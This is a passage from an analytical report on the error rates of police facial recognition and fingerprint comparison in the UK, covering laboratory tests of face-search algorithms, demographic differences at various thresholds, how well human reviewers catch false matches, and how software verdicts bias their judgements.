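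The FBI has since required examiners to record what they see in a crime-scene print before they look at any candidate. In the riskiest cases, such as an identification that rests on a single print, a second examiner now works without knowing the first one's conclusion. An FBI study cited in the 2011 review supports this change, since independent second examinations caught every false identification. But both examiners compare the same two prints, so a resemblance that misleads one careful examiner may also mislead the other.

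## How image quality, demographics and the threshold change the error rate

The same software, searching the same gallery, can make almost no errors with some photographs and usually return the wrong person with others. The error rate depends heavily on the quality of the photograph, who is in it and the threshold the operators set.

### The test of the UK's national search

Face searches of the Police National Database use Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5. The National Physical Laboratory tested this software for the Home Office, which published the results in December 2025. The test reused volunteers' photographs collected for the Metropolitan Police in 2022, including custody-style portraits, smartphone and camera pictures taken indoors and outdoors, and selfies. The laboratory added one portrait of each volunteer to a gallery of real custody photographs, then searched the gallery using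 the volunteers' other pictures as probes. The gallery held about 30,000 images from each of six groups: Asian, Black and white women and men.

Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, and the groups hardly differed. Clear differences appeared once the laboratory applied thresholds. The first three columns of figures in the table give the FPIR, the share of searches for people not in the gallery that returned somebody. The last column gives the share of searches for people in the gallery that found them at a threshold of 0.90, where no group had any false matches.

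| Group | FPIR at 0.70 | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.85 | Found at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

With women and men combined, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at a threshold of 0.80 was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. At the same threshold, the rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

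The exact ratios between groups are uncertain. For white volunteers, the standard error, a measure of sampling uncertainty, is as large as the 0.04% estimate itself, as it would be if a single volunteer had produced all the false matches. For the 60 Black women, it is 2.6 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. But the gap between Black and white women is too large to be explained by chance.

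The Home Office has not published the threshold police use, so these rates may not apply to it. The Home Office says the system finds over 99% of people at that setting, which suggests a threshold of 0.80 or lower. At 0.75, the FPIR was 38.5% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. Quoting "over 99%" alongside the false match rates for 0.80 may therefore understate the errors at the setting police use.

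### Why groups differ at the same threshold

A small difference in typical scores can produce a large difference in errors, because only the very highest scores between strangers cause false matches. Suppose pairs of strangers score 0.30 on average in group A and 0.35 in group B, and the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. At a threshold of 0.80, about one pair in 3.5 million from group A is a false match, compared with one in 290,000 from group B. If the gallery holds 30,000 images of each group and the comparisons are independent, the FPIR is 0.9% for A and 9.7% for B.

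Raising the threshold to 0.85 cuts these rates to 0.06% for A and 0.9% for B, but B's rate is now 15 times A's, up from 11 times. The National Physical Laboratory also found that a higher threshold reduced false matches for every group but increased the relative imbalance between them. In the invented example, police could equalise the rates by using thresholds of 0.80 for A and 0.85 for B, but they would first have to classify the person in every probe by group.

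The laboratory measured the differences but did not investigate their causes. One likely cause is that some groups appear less often in a network's training photographs, so the network may be worse at telling apart two people from those groups. Cameras can also contribute, since underexposure removes more detail from dark skin.

Different groups can also have different errors. Asian volunteers had more false matches than white volunteers at a threshold of 0.80 but fewer missed matches at 0.90, as one would expect if their scores were generally higher, both against their own photos and against other people's. Black women had the most false matches at 0.80, while at 0.90 the software missed Black men most often, in 17% of searches. A threshold high enough to remove the false matches would therefore also make the software miss Black men more often.

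Even at a known threshold, the laboratory's rates do not apply directly to the national gallery, because the test gave each group an equal number of images. In the arrest figures that the laboratory used for comparison, white men make up about 69% of the people in these six groups and Black women about 1%. If the national gallery has similar proportions, a search for a white man involves almost 70 times as many comparisons within his own group as a search for a Black woman does within hers, and most false matches occur within a group. That would narrow the gap between the two groups' rates per search, and could reverse it.

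The mix of people searched for also affects which groups appear among the wrong candidates. When the laboratory weighted its probes to match the demographics of arrests, Asian men were about 7% of the people searched for but 27% of the top-ranked wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men were 29% of those candidates, up from 4% when every group was searched for equally often. The laboratory concluded that the mix of probes can affect the demographic balance of the candidate list more than the algorithm does.

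### Other algorithms and the NIST results

The laboratory had earlier tested software from NEC, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* reports that the software produced no false matches at thresholds of 0.64 or higher, and eight at 0.60 to 0.62, with no statistically significant difference between groups. At 0.56, it falsely identified 33 people, 22 of them Black. Eight errors are too few to show any but an extreme difference, so the result at 0.60 to 0.62 is weak evidence that the software treated the groups equally. The same applies to Cognitec's software at 0.85, where the laboratory considered the differences too small to test.

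In NIST's demographic results for Cognitec, the worst-affected group is West African women aged 65 and over. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the false match rate for this group fell from 1.9% with a 2018 algorithm to 0.5% with one that the company submitted in 2024. At 0.5%, one pair of different women in 200 still scores as a match at NIST's setting. This rate is per comparison, unlike the laboratory's rates, which are per search.

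The British police version dates from 2020. Cognitec told Biometric Update that the 2024 algorithm falls between this version and the company's current product in accuracy and bias. Updating the software might have reduced the differences years ago, but only a test of the newer version on police images could show by how much.

### How police raised the threshold and lowered it again

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that, before the laboratory's test, Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men, and varying performance across racial groups. Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the differences, but the council reversed the order after forces complained.

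Wilding and Boffey place the reversal in the month after the threshold increase. The 2026 police inspection, as Biometric Update describes it, places both the notice to chief constables and the reversal in November 2024. The two accounts agree if the council ordered the increase in October, informed chief constables in November and lowered the threshold later that month. The reversal therefore probably came about two months after chiefs learned of the bias.

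The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% at the lower threshold to 14% at the higher one. According to council documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The council accepted that the increase had significantly reduced the bias, but judged that it had also significantly damaged police work.

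The forces' argument has some merit, because a search result is only a lead and a missed match may leave an offender unidentified. But the fall in the number of searches that return a possible match does not measure how many offenders the police failed to find, because some of the lost matches were wrong.

A rough calculation shows how much the effect of raising the threshold depends on image quality. Suppose the higher threshold was 0.90 and the police images were as good as the laboratory's, so the software found 92% of people in the gallery and returned no strangers. If 14 searches in 100 returned somebody, about 15 of the 100 people searched for must have been in the gallery. At the lower threshold, the software would have found almost all 15, and the other 41 of the 56 searches that returned somebody would have returned only strangers. With the higher threshold, the police would therefore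 have missed about one more correct match per 100 searches.

But if the images were poor, many correct matches would have scored below the higher threshold, and the loss could have been much greater. The numbers of correct and false matches the police lost would do much to settle the argument, but neither the Home Office nor the council appears to have published them.

The Home Office's main defence is human review, and it notes that police have reissued their guidance since the test. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* also lists more training, oversight reporting and equality assessments. These steps may reduce the harm from a false match, but they leave the software's error rate unchanged. They also depend on reviewers being able to reject look-alikes.

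Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, called the bias "in-built" and concerning. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy head of the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. After the 2026 inspection, the campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that police were still searching at biased settings.

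Evidence of harm from the national search is limited. According to the council documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from it by November 2025. But nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match, and the inspectors could not say for certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

### What a poor photograph does to the score

The laboratory's pictures had about 200 pixels between the eyes. Staff retook most kinds of picture if they were blurred or the volunteer's eyes were shut. The volunteers' gallery portraits came from the same 2022 collection as the probes, so the test included almost no ageing. An image from CCTV might have 20 pixels between the eyes, show the face from above and be years newer than the custody photograph it is compared with.

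Each of these problems affects the template in its own way:

- **Blur and low resolution** remove fine detail, such as the exact edge of an eyelid. Software can enlarge a small face to the size the network needs, but the added pixels are estimates based on their neighbours. Faces that differ mainly in fine detail then become harder to separate.
- **Low light** leaves less contrast and adds random specks, which the network may treat as part of the face. It can also hide landmarks, so the software may crop the face in the wrong place.
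- **Angle** hides part of the face. The software can straighten a tilted head, but it cannot recover a cheek that the camera never saw.
- **Ageing** changes the face itself. Even two excellent photographs may score low if the person has gained weight or lost hair between them.

Poor images usually lower the scores between pictures of the same person. Suppose a clear still of the man from the bus scores 0.91 against his custody photograph, while a blurred one scores 0.78. If the threshold is 0.80, a search with the blurred still leaves him off the list. Blur may lower the scores with strangers too, but it can also raise some of them by removing details that distinguish two people. If one stranger now scores 0.81, the reviewer sees the stranger and not the man. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would bring him back but also let in more strangers.

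Editing a probe can reduce errors or cause them. Cropping out a second face removes a possible source of error. In the laboratory's test, small faces in the background caused some false recognitions, and staff had to mark the eyes by hand in 28 probes with odd results. Brightening a dark image may help the software find the landmarks, but it cannot restore detail the camera did not record. AI tools that "restore" a blurred face are riskier because they fill in plausible detail learned from other people's faces. The software then compares a partly invented face with the gallery, and a stranger who resembles that face may score highest. The operator may also find the image more convincing because it looks sharp.

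### From the laboratory to the street

A trial in Essex shows how much worse results can be outside the laboratory. The trial used live cameras, so its figures do not apply directly to searches with CCTV stills, but many of the difficulties are similar, including movement, uneven light and faces turned away from the camera.

The National Physical Laboratory found that software from Corsight, Essex Police's supplier, recognised 89% of people on the watchlist. Paid actors later walked past the force's cameras in a 2025 University of Cambridge study. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the system recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at the force's threshold of 55, and that false identifications were extremely rare. The two tests may have used different versions of the software, so the street conditions may not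 explain the whole drop.

Essex Police had also planned to set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" to treat groups equally. That figure came from the laboratory's test of NEC's software, which has a different scale from the software the force used.

The 2026 inspection found that British police had uploaded blurred photographs and frames with several faces for retrospective searches, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, which relays a Guardian report.

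### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from the French company Idemia to replace Cognitec's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test on the same photographs. Every correct match scored at least 3,981 on Idemia's scale, and no stranger scored above 3,051. A threshold of 3,500 therefore produced no false matches and no missed matches for any group.

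This result is much better than Cognitec's, but the differences between groups reappeared at thresholds outside the gap. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive identification rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although the laboratory did not find the ethnic differences statistically significant. At 7,727, the software found 90.2% of Black women and 96.0% of white men.

In police use, the gap between the scores of correct and false matches could narrow, because poor probe images would lower the scores of correct matches and a gallery about a hundred times larger would contain closer look-alikes with higher scores. If the two ranges of scores overlap, police will again have to choose between false matches and missed ones. The Home Office plans to monitor the new service but leaves changes to the national setting to the police "as a matter of operational policy", so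 a reversal like the one in 2024 would still be possible.

The Home Office expected to begin operational testing in early 2026. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government now plans to make the algorithm available to police forces in 2027.

### Why the operator cannot see the error rate

An operator can see that a still is blurred but cannot tell how much the blur has raised the chance of a false match. A score of 0.82 looks the same whether it comes from two clear portraits or from a portrait and a dark CCTV image. Measuring the error rate for such images would require thousands of searches with similar pictures of people whose identity and presence in the gallery were known. The laboratory warns that scores can shift with image quality and that police may need to adjust the threshold for each use.

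The public knows even less about the national search. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold it currently uses. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police do publish their threshold for live cameras, which is 0.64, and that South Wales requires "a full rationale" for going lower.

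Operators learn little about missed matches from daily use of the system, because when they reject every candidate, they seldom find out whether the person was in the gallery.

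## How well people compare faces and fingerprints

A reviewer can catch a false match only by telling two similar strangers apart. Researchers have tested passport officers, forensic examiners and members of the public on this task, mostly without showing them the software's result.

### Why friends are easy and strangers are hard

Most people would recognise a friend in a blurred CCTV still because they have seen that face tired, laughing, side-on and badly lit, and know how much it can vary. A reviewer who has never met the man pictured has only two pictures to compare. If the cheeks look fuller in one, the reviewer has to guess whether the man has gained weight or the pictures show two different men.

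People make errors up to 20% of the time when comparing unfamiliar faces, even in sharp, evenly lit photographs taken from the front, according to *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, note that this difficulty often surprises participants, perhaps because recognising people they know is so easy.

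White and colleagues tested whether people who match strangers' faces for a living do it better than other people. At the Sydney Passport Office, students walked up to the desks of 30 passport officers, who each had ten seconds to decide whether a photograph on a laptop showed that student or a similar-looking one. The officers accepted 14% of the wrong photographs and rejected 6% of the right ones. The conditions made the task easier, since the photographs were only days old and the experimenter had to pick each look-alike from a group of 17 people.

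Two years later, the researchers gave passport officers and untrained students pairs of photographs to compare. One photograph in each pair was new, and the other was either two years old or from a current passport or driving licence. The two groups together got 71% of the same-person pairs and 89% of the different-person pairs right. The officers took much longer to answer, but they did better than the students in only one of the four conditions, and only slightly. On a standard face-matching test they scored 79%, against 81% for the general population. Years in the job made no difference in any of the tests. White and colleagues suggest that officers do not learn from experience because they rarely find out whether a decision was right.

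### Separating ability from caution

An officer who rejected every photograph would catch every impostor but also turn away every honest applicant. A single error rate can therefore be a poor measure of how well someone tells same-person pairs from different-person pairs. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates this ability from the person's readiness to say yes. It uses the hit rate H, which is the share of same-person pairs that the reviewer accepts, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of different-person pairs that the reviewer accepts.

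d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −[Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)] / 2

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The sensitivity, d′, is 0 for someone who accepts strangers as often as true matches, and rises as the person gets better at telling the two apart. The criterion, c, is positive for someone who leans towards answering "different people" and negative for someone who leans towards "same person".

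Suppose reviewers accept 67% of pairs from the same person and 8.5% of pairs from different people. Φ⁻¹(0.67) is 0.44 and Φ⁻¹(0.085) is −1.37, so the sensitivity is 0.44 + 1.37 = 1.81 and the criterion is −(0.44 − 1.37) / 2, or about 0.46. These reviewers have moderate ability and lean towards rejecting pairs.

Reviewers with the same sensitivity but a criterion of 0 would accept 82% of true pairs and 18% of strangers. They would see differences just as well but wrongly accept strangers twice as often. Anything that makes reviewers more willing to say yes, which may include a verdict on the screen, can increase wrong acceptances in this way.

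The criterion changes readily from one task to another. In the first Sydney test, the error rates give a c of about −0.24, so the officers leaned towards accepting. In the test with older photographs, c was about 0.35 for officers and students together, so they leaned towards rejecting. In the experiments in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, people who saw no verdict accepted 74% to 88% of same-person pairs, but also 31% to 60% of different-person pairs. An organisation therefore cannot assume its reviewers will be cautious just because reviewers in an experiment were.

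### Look-alikes chosen by software

The rates of 67% and 8.5% come from the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, which used pairs of faces that four commercial algorithms had scored as very similar. In it, 801 people without training in face comparison judged 12 pairs each, all chosen with the same algorithm. Nine pairs showed different people and three showed the same person. The reviewers saw the pairs one at a time on a tablet, with no score or verdict, and answered on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. They had no time limit, though most finished within ten minutes. The figures below count "not sure" as "different".

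The different-person pairs came from three bands of similarity. The lowest band contains pairs that would pass a threshold with a false match rate (FMR) of one in 1,000 but not a threshold with an FMR of one in 10,000. Each of the next two bands is ten times stricter than the one before.

| Band | Pairs of strangers in this band, per 10 million | Share that reviewers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
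| Lower | 9,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| Medium | 900 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| Higher | 90 | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

(The 10% follows from the published d′ and c.) The software's most convincing mistakes were thus the hardest for people to catch. At the strictest setting, reviewers' detection of false matches fell from 91.5% to 79%, and wrong acceptances more than doubled. Edakoth and colleagues overstate the change when they write that detection "dropped by more than half".

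A stricter threshold still leaves fewer errors after review. At the measured rates, reviewers would wrongly accept about 765 of the 9,000 pairs in the lower band and 19 of the 90 in the higher band. The true numbers would probably be lower, because the researchers tested only the highest-scoring pairs in each band. But when a police force raises its threshold, reviewers are likely to reject a smaller share of the false matches that remain.

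Edakoth and colleagues interpret the fall in c as reviewers becoming less cautious with the hardest pairs. A simpler explanation is that the strangers in the higher band may have looked more alike, which would raise the false-alarm rate even if reviewers kept the same standards. All three rows use the same hit rate of 67%, so under the formulas any rise in the false-alarm rate lowers c by half as much as d′. Reviewers also saw the pairs in random order and did not know which band a pair came from.

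Reviewers also rejected a third of the true pairs. The test deliberately used hard ones, the lowest-scoring same-person pairs for each algorithm, but each still scored higher than every pair of strangers in the test. A strict enough threshold would therefore have sorted all the pairs correctly without human review.

The nearly twofold difference between algorithms appeared in the higher band. The published figures imply that reviewers in that band accepted about 17% of false matches from two of the algorithms and 29% from the worst.

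The strictest band contained only nine different pairs, so another nine might have given a noticeably different figure from 21%, even with the same large number of reviewers. Showing three stranger pairs for every true pair may also have encouraged people to answer "different". The experiment used only good-quality photographs and no pairs beyond an FMR of one in a million, whereas the closest stranger among 19 million images could be rarer than that. The researchers expect reviewers to do worse on such pairs and trained examiners to do better, but they tested neither prediction.

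### Choosing from a candidate list

Police reviewers usually face a list, which gives them more chances to go wrong. If a reviewer wrongly accepts 8.5% of look-alikes and judges eight of them separately, the chance of accepting at least one is 51%. (Real reviewers also compare the candidates with one another, so their judgements are not separate.)

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, built lists of this kind from Australian passport photographs, using an earlier version of Cognitec's DBScan, the product behind the UK's national search. The software searched more than a million images for each applicant and returned the eight most similar strangers. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring stranger with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say he or she was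 not there. In the main comparison, they had 18 seconds per list.

| Group | People tested | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport staff who review lists in their daily work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% without finding a single applicant. The reviewers found some applicants, but their correct choices did not make up for the strangers they wrongly picked. The passport staff made about 60 such checks a day, and those with more years of service did no better.

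The examiners picked the wrong face less often than the others did, but when the applicant was on the list, they were just as likely to say that he or she was not there. If the same is true of police examiners, having them do the reviews would prevent some false accusations but would not reduce the number of suspects whom reviewers overlook.

White and colleagues also compared their results with a 1999 experiment in which people made errors on 30% of ten-photograph line-ups. Ageing between photographs taken years apart explains part of the difference, because it makes the right person harder to find, but it doesn't explain why people also did badly on lists that did not contain the applicant. White and colleagues attribute this to the closer look-alikes that a search of a million faces finds. Participants also did slightly worse when the applicant was white (48% correct) than when the applicant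 was not (52%), an unexpected result that supports this explanation. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more faces from which to choose a close look-alike for a white applicant.

The researchers estimated from these results that a working system could be half as accurate as its software. The estimate applies only where the right person is on half the lists. As few as one in 400 passport applications may be fraudulent, and in Scotland only about 2% of police searches led to a positive match or lead. A reviewer who almost never sees a true match may get used to rejecting candidates, which would reduce wrong acceptances but cause more misses.

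### Specialists, algorithms and second opinions

Forensic examiners normally take much longer than 18 seconds. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave five groups the same 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The students did the test in one sitting, and everyone else had three months. Facial examiners prepare evidence for court, while facial reviewers make quicker comparisons to produce leads, so the reviewers' work is closer to that of a police operator with a candidate list. Super-recognisers have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces.

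Phillips and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a participant rates a randomly chosen same-person pair higher than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Group | People tested | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
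| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

The differences between the top three groups were too small to be statistically reliable. Extra time alone cannot explain why these groups did well, because the fingerprint examiners had the same three months. But each of the three groups included at least one person who scored below the typical student, so a job title does not guarantee ability.

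The examiners were rarely confident in a wrong answer. They gave the strongest "same person" rating to less than 1% of the different-person pairs, while students did so much more often. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, later found that examiners use the whole rating scale, while super-recognisers' answers cluster at the confident ends. An investigator told that a colleague is certain should therefore ask what kind of specialist the colleague is.

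Of four algorithms given the same test, one from 2015 did as well as the median student, and the better of two from 2017 scored 0.96, slightly above the median examiner.

Phillips and colleagues then averaged the ratings of people who had worked separately. If one reviewer rates photos of two different people +2 for "same" and another rates them −3, the average is −0.5, which correctly indicates "different" despite the first reviewer's mistake. With four examiners or three super-recognisers, the median AUC reached 1.0. Ten students together reached only 0.88, less than one typical examiner. Averaging one examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm also gave 1.0 and worked better than combining two examiners, presumably because people and software make different mistakes.

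A police force could copy the averaging of human judgements if its reviewers worked separately, unlike the examiners who confirmed the Mayfield match. Combining those judgements with software scores would be harder to copy. Phillips and colleagues chose pairs that had been hard for people and for algorithms from 2006, so the newer algorithms' scores played no part in the selection. In a search, the software has already picked the candidate for its high score, so adding that score to the reviewer's judgement would count it twice.

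### Fingerprint examiners and look-alike prints

The Mayfield error prompted the FBI to seek evidence on how often examiners are wrong, according to the National Institute of Justice's *History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study*. The resulting "black box" study gave examiners prints of known origin and recorded their conclusions but not how they reached them. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* reports that the study found a false identification rate of 0.1% and that examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of true matches.

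Error rates can be far higher on prints deliberately chosen to look alike. Duke Law's *Fingerprint error rate on close non matches* (2020) reprints the abstract of a study by Jay Koehler and Shiquan Liu, who analysed a compulsory proficiency test taken by 125 fingerprint agencies. The test included two pairs of very similar prints from different people. On one pair, 17 of 107 agencies declared a false match (15.9%), and on the other, 27 of 96 did (28.1%). Two pairs are too few to give a general error rate.

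The test closest to current practice used pairs of prints produced by searches of the FBI's current database. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) assigned 100 pairs to each of 156 examiners, and 80 of the 100 pairs came from different people. The examiners could also answer "inconclusive" or judge a print to be of no value.

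| Examiner's answer | Prints from the same finger | Prints from different people |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| No value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

Hicklin and colleagues found no sign that the larger database had increased false identifications, and they suggest that laboratories' precautions may be working. One examiner made most of the false identifications. No two examiners made the same false identification, but 15% of wrong exclusions were repeated by another examiner. An independent second examiner should therefore be better at catching false identifications than wrong exclusions.

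The 0.2% figure is a share of all responses to prints from different people, including those where examiners declined to decide. Among definite answers, about 0.3% were wrong. About 1% of identifications were false, which an investigator would also want to know. To and Cuellar (2026) count 2,830 responses to same-finger pairs and 11,394 to other pairs in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, which works out at roughly 1,770 correct identifications and 23 false ones. The share of false identifications would rise if true matches were rarer than the roughly one in five in this data.

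The gap between 0.2% and 28% probably comes mostly from which pairs of prints the studies used. For many crime-scene prints, even the most similar stranger's print in the database may be easy to exclude. Koehler and Liu's figures apply to cases in which the database contains a stranger's print that is very similar. The crime-scene prints in the newer study came from only 23 people, so that study may have included few such cases.

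Missing answers make all these rates less certain. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* re-examines a palm print test in which 328 examiners enrolled but only 226 returned any answers. For 117 of the 126 different-source pairs, at least one examiner answered "inconclusive". If examiners skip the hardest comparisons or call them inconclusive, the published error rate covers the easier ones.

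A second examiner seems to reduce false positives. In the *Miami Dade Research Study*, the false positive rate was 3.0% for single examiners and 0.0% after another examiner verified the decision. There were only 532 verified decisions, compared with 4,536 by single examiners, so rare errors could still get through.

Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, accept that examiners can be very accurate but object that the field relies on a handful of studies showing this and has no standard method. If every examiner works differently, a low average error rate does not show which method produced it, and a laboratory cannot reproduce it by following the same steps.

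### Whether training closes the gap

All but three of the Sydney passport officers had taken a short course that taught them to break the face into parts and compare each one. The course gave them no measurable advantage over students. Edakoth and colleagues cite other research in which novices improved when told to concentrate on specific features, so the result may depend on which features a course teaches. Telling people whether their answers were right also helps, but White and colleagues describe the gains as modest.

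The examiners' better results do not show whether longer training helps. Examiners receive more training than other staff, but they also discuss cases with skilled colleagues, and some may have stayed in the job because they were good at it from the start.

Natural ability can make a large difference to how well people compare faces. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers, who are naturally very good at recognising faces, judged 76% of candidate lists correctly, compared with 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students. On a test with single pairs of faces, the figures were 97%, 90% and 82%. The study had too few people to establish a difference between super-recognisers and examiners, but both groups did much better than students on the lists. *Selecting police super-recognisers* also found that police super-recognisers performed better than other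 people on tests that used look-alikes from facial recognition software.

These results support testing reviewers before giving them the job. Individual passport staff and examiners scored from 20% to 85% on the candidate lists, a much wider range than the difference between the group averages. White and colleagues recommend selection tests that copy the actual work, such as picking a face from a list. The label "super-recogniser" is not enough, because researchers and police forces define it differently (Bate, Portch and Mestry, 2021, *When two fields collide*).

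Selection and training reduce errors but do not eliminate them. Even the super-recognisers got about a quarter of the lists wrong. Examiners do better with more time, but a busy search service lacks that time. Phillips and colleagues note that a forensic comparison typically takes days or weeks. If each of the roughly 25,000 monthly searches of the UK's national gallery took an examiner only one day, the work would require about 1,200 full-time examiners.

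## How a machine's verdict changes the reviewer's judgement

Unlike participants in most of the experiments described so far, a police reviewer knows from the start that the software picked each candidate for looking like the person in the probe. This knowledge can cause automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own observations or other evidence should lead them to reject it.

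### Settling for less resemblance, or looking less carefully

A reviewer who sees the word "match" beside two faces may examine them as closely as ever but accept a weaker resemblance. In signal detection theory, the criterion c falls and the sensitivity d′ stays the same, so the reviewer accepts more strangers and more true matches. Another reviewer may rely on the software and look less carefully. This lowers d′, and the reviewer accepts more strangers but fewer true matches.

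Suppose a reviewer working alone accepts 70% of same-person pairs and 20% of different-person pairs, and a "match" verdict raises the 20% to 25%. If only the criterion moved, the reviewer would accept about 76% of same-person pairs. If only sensitivity fell, the reviewer would accept about 64% of them. An experiment can therefore distinguish the two effects by including both kinds of pair.

Reviewers can also overrule a correct verdict. This is the opposite of automation bias, but the same person can make both errors. A strict criterion can cause it, and so can low sensitivity, because a reviewer who often misjudges faces will often disagree with a machine that rarely misjudges them.

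### What a "same person" label does

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, recruited 376 volunteers in Maryland and excluded 33 who had misjudged pairs of celebrities, leaving 343. Each volunteer rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another person. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

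| Label | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

A wrong "same" label increased wrong acceptances from 19% to 25%. Fysh and Bindemann, who ran the earlier experiments in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, had suspected that labels draw attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues disagree, because volunteers' ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones (d′) hardly changed, while they became more inclined to give the answer on the label. Howard's data mostly support this view. Volunteers who saw a "same" label also accepted slightly more of the true pairs, which a loss of attention alone would not produce. But d′ was a little lower with that label, and the experiment was too small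 to rule out a slight loss of attention.

The labels had a modest average effect on the ratings. A pair labelled "same" scored 0.39 of a point higher than the same pair labelled "different". The shift of "a full step" described in the paper's summary applies only to the middle of the scale, where a label could turn "not sure" into "somewhat certain". Unfortunately, most look-alikes are also likely to fall there.

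Labels attributed to a human had the same effect as labels attributed to a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than a computer's (8%). A second reviewer who knows the first reviewer's conclusion may therefore be influenced by it as much as the first reviewer is by the software.

Half the labels in this experiment were "different people". A police reviewer sees no equivalent label, because a candidate list shows only the highest-scoring faces, so each one is implicitly labelled "possibly the same person".

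### When the machine is nearly always right

Unlike following a random label, following a good machine can improve a person's accuracy. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, ran five online experiments with members of the British public. Participants first judged 84 pairs alone, then another 84 with the computer's answer shown. The answers came from a real neural network, which had judged all the pairs correctly. The researchers created mistakes by reversing some of its answers. In most of the experiments, they reversed the answers for the pairs closest to the network's threshold. They told participants to correct the computer when they thought it was wrong.

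| Computer's answers | Computer alone | People alone | People with the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Verdict and similarity value | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| More mistakes | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Almost half wrong | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Wrong on pairs that are easy for people | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Wrong on pairs that are hard for people | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

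The good computers helped participants, but the participants still did worse than the computers did alone. In the first row, the computer gave 82 correct answers out of 84, and the average participant finished with about 70. A participant with that score must have overruled at least 12 of the computer's correct answers, when only two of its answers were wrong. The participants knew exactly how accurate the computer was.

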